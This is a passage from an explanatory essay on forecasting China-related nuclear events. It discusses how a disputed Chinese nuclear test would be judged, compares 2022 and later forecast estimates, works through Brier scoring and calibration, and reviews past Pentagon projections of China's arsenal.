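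That judge is the Arms Control Association, an American group that publishes a count of the world's nuclear tests, *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. The version reviewed in October 2025 lists 45 Chinese tests, the last on July 29, 1996. That version predates the Geneva speech, but the association has not accepted the charge since. Its director, Daryl Kimball, said in the association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that the available seismic data were inconclusive and that nobody had independently confirmed the accusations. In November 2026, the association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* still described the event as a treaty violation only "if confirmed as a nuclear explosion".

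The tally's rule is looser than this. It counts tests "announced or reported by governments" or by intergovernmental organizations, and an American accusation is arguably a report by a government. Under the forecast question's rules, however, the association judges whether there is enough evidence. If the two standards conflicted, Metaculus could decide. It doesn't appear to have published a resolution.

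The association's tally leaves out an earlier doubtful case. Air samples taken in 2010 contained traces of xenon and barium, and one researcher argued from them that North Korea had carried out two small tests that spring. Seismologists at Columbia University then found that no ordinary underground explosion larger than one ton could have taken place. The Chinese case is the reverse, with a tremor but no known radioactive trace, and neither kind of evidence was enough alone.

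The choice of judge has a weakness too. The association campaigns for the test ban, and Kimball has warned that a return to testing would be a strategic disaster, so it has an interest in not giving Trump a reason to test. Its caution is still justified here, since NORSAR and the CTBTO reached the same conclusion, but a forecaster should consider how the judge is likely to treat weak evidence as well as what China will do.

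More information could come too late to settle the nuclear test question. The United States made its detailed accusation more than five and a half years after the alleged test. If a test in December 2026 took as long to become public, the accusation would come in 2032. The question on neural networks allows ten extra years for evidence to emerge, but the published rules for the nuclear test question include no such extension.

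If the treaty were in force, inspectors could examine a suspicious site at short notice, but nine countries that must ratify it first have not done so. On September 30, 2026, American scientists set off an underground chemical explosion to improve the detection of small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment* (2026). Visits to each other's nuclear sites might help the United States and China settle their dispute. CNN reported in October that American and Chinese officials had informally discussed such visits and that the Chinese had raised the idea, but senior Chinese officials told the Arms Control Association's magazine that they had not raised it.

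### The forecasts of 2022 and the later estimates

Hu and colleagues published estimates for two similar events before 2030.

| Event | 2022 forecast, before 2028 | Later estimate, before 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| China abandons no first use | 5% | 7.9% |
| Nuclear test | 8% (China only) | 7.2% (China or the United States) |

The deadlines are two years apart, but each forecast covered roughly five years from when it was made. The estimated chance that China abandons no first use therefore rose from about 1% a year to about 1.6%. This may reflect greater worry about China or just a different group of forecasters. The definitions could also matter, since the 2022 question counts a deliberate first strike as abandonment and the later estimate is about China renouncing its pledge.

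The testing figures are harder to reconcile. A test by either country can't be less likely than a test by China alone, so the later group gave China at most 7.2%. One would expect Trump's threat to test to make the combined figure much higher than the old Chinese one, but the report by Hu and colleagues is dated 2025, and participants may have made their estimates before his announcement that October. They may also have been thinking of an open return to testing, not a secret blast of a few tons.

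### Scoring the forecasts

The squared-error score described earlier is called the Brier score. For n questions, it is the average

B = [(f₁ − o₁)² + (f₂ − o₂)² + … + (fₙ − oₙ)²] / n

where f is each forecast and o is its outcome, 1 or 0. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25.

Suppose none of the four events with forecasts of 27%, 19%, 5% and 8% happens by 2028. The 2022 forecasters would then score

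(0.27² + 0.19² + 0.05² + 0.08²) / 4 = 0.029

Someone who knew nothing about China and forecast 0% for everything would do better than this, even though it looks excellent. The next table compares the 2022 forecasts with four invented alternatives.

| Forecasts | Score if none of the four happens | Score if only the US–China incident happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0% for each | 0 | 0.250 |
| Half the 2022 forecasts | 0.007 | 0.210 |
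| The 2022 forecasts | 0.029 | 0.184 |
| Twice the 2022 forecasts | 0.118 | 0.178 |
| 50% for each | 0.250 | 0.250 |

With only four questions, the scores depend mostly on luck. A single collision in the South China Sea would reverse the order of the first four rows, moving the person who doubled every forecast from fourth place to first.

The difficulty is worse for events as unlikely as nuclear war. Suppose 20 possible disasters are independent and each has a true chance of 1%. One forecaster correctly says 1% for each, and another says 0.1%. There is an 82% chance that none of the disasters happens, in which case the second forecaster scores better even though their estimates were ten times too low.

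Over enough questions, the first forecaster will have the better score. But the average advantage is only 0.00008 per question, and a single disaster changes the difference between their scores by 0.018. It would take about 2,000 questions for the advantage to reach twice the typical random variation. A logarithmic score, which penalizes forecasters much more for calling an event nearly impossible when it then happens, would reduce that to about 1,100, which is still more US–China nuclear crises than anyone will see.

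Calibration has the same limits, and good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful. Suppose 20 of 100 possible events happen. A forecaster who gives every event a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.16, where lower is better. A second forecaster gives 20 events an 80% chance, of which 16 happen, and the other 80 a 5% chance, of which four happen. The second forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but scores 0.07, because those forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. There are too few cases of nuclear use to check either calibration or this ability to separate events.

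### What past records can show

Forecasts of China's arsenal are a better test of nuclear expertise, because outsiders eventually learn roughly how many warheads China has. Early American forecasts were too high. In 1984, the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, a number China still hasn't reached. In 1999, the agency projected more than 460 by 2020, but in 2020 the Pentagon estimated that China had a number in the low 200s.

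An analyst who learned from this to discount American warnings would then have underestimated China's buildup. By the Pentagon's count, China's arsenal roughly tripled between 2020 and 2024, to more than 600 warheads. In 2021, the Pentagon projected 700 by 2027, and China may fall slightly short of that if it keeps adding only about 20 a year. In 2022, the Pentagon projected 1,500 by 2035, but it left that figure out of its next three reports. Rombach still used that projection in August 2026.

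Kristensen and colleagues think the Pentagon got its long-range projections by assuming that the growth of 2019 to 2023 would continue. Extending a trend is often reasonable, but it fails when a government changes course, as China's did around 2020, and nuclear escalation would be an even sharper break with the past.

Some well-known forecasters have recently underestimated how much AI would change, and by late 2026 they had moved their dates for superhuman systems earlier. Faster AI progress has only a limited effect on the 2022 forecasts for nuclear command, because those forecasts also depend on governments revealing what they have done. The forecaster whose figures Wehsener and colleagues published thought that if China adopted neural networks, there was a 15% chance this would become public. Even if that forecaster had been certain of adoption, the forecast would have risen only from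 10.5% to 15%.

The same arithmetic applies to forecasts made by AI. A program can answer thousands of questions about elections, prices and border clashes, so it could quickly build a record long enough to compare with those of the best human forecasters. If it did better, that would be a good reason to trust it on the early steps of a scenario, such as whether China will seize a Philippine outpost. It could also catch contradictions like those that led the 2024 survey's researchers to discard a third of participants' sets of conditional answers. But running the program more times wouldn't give it more nuclear crises to learn from.
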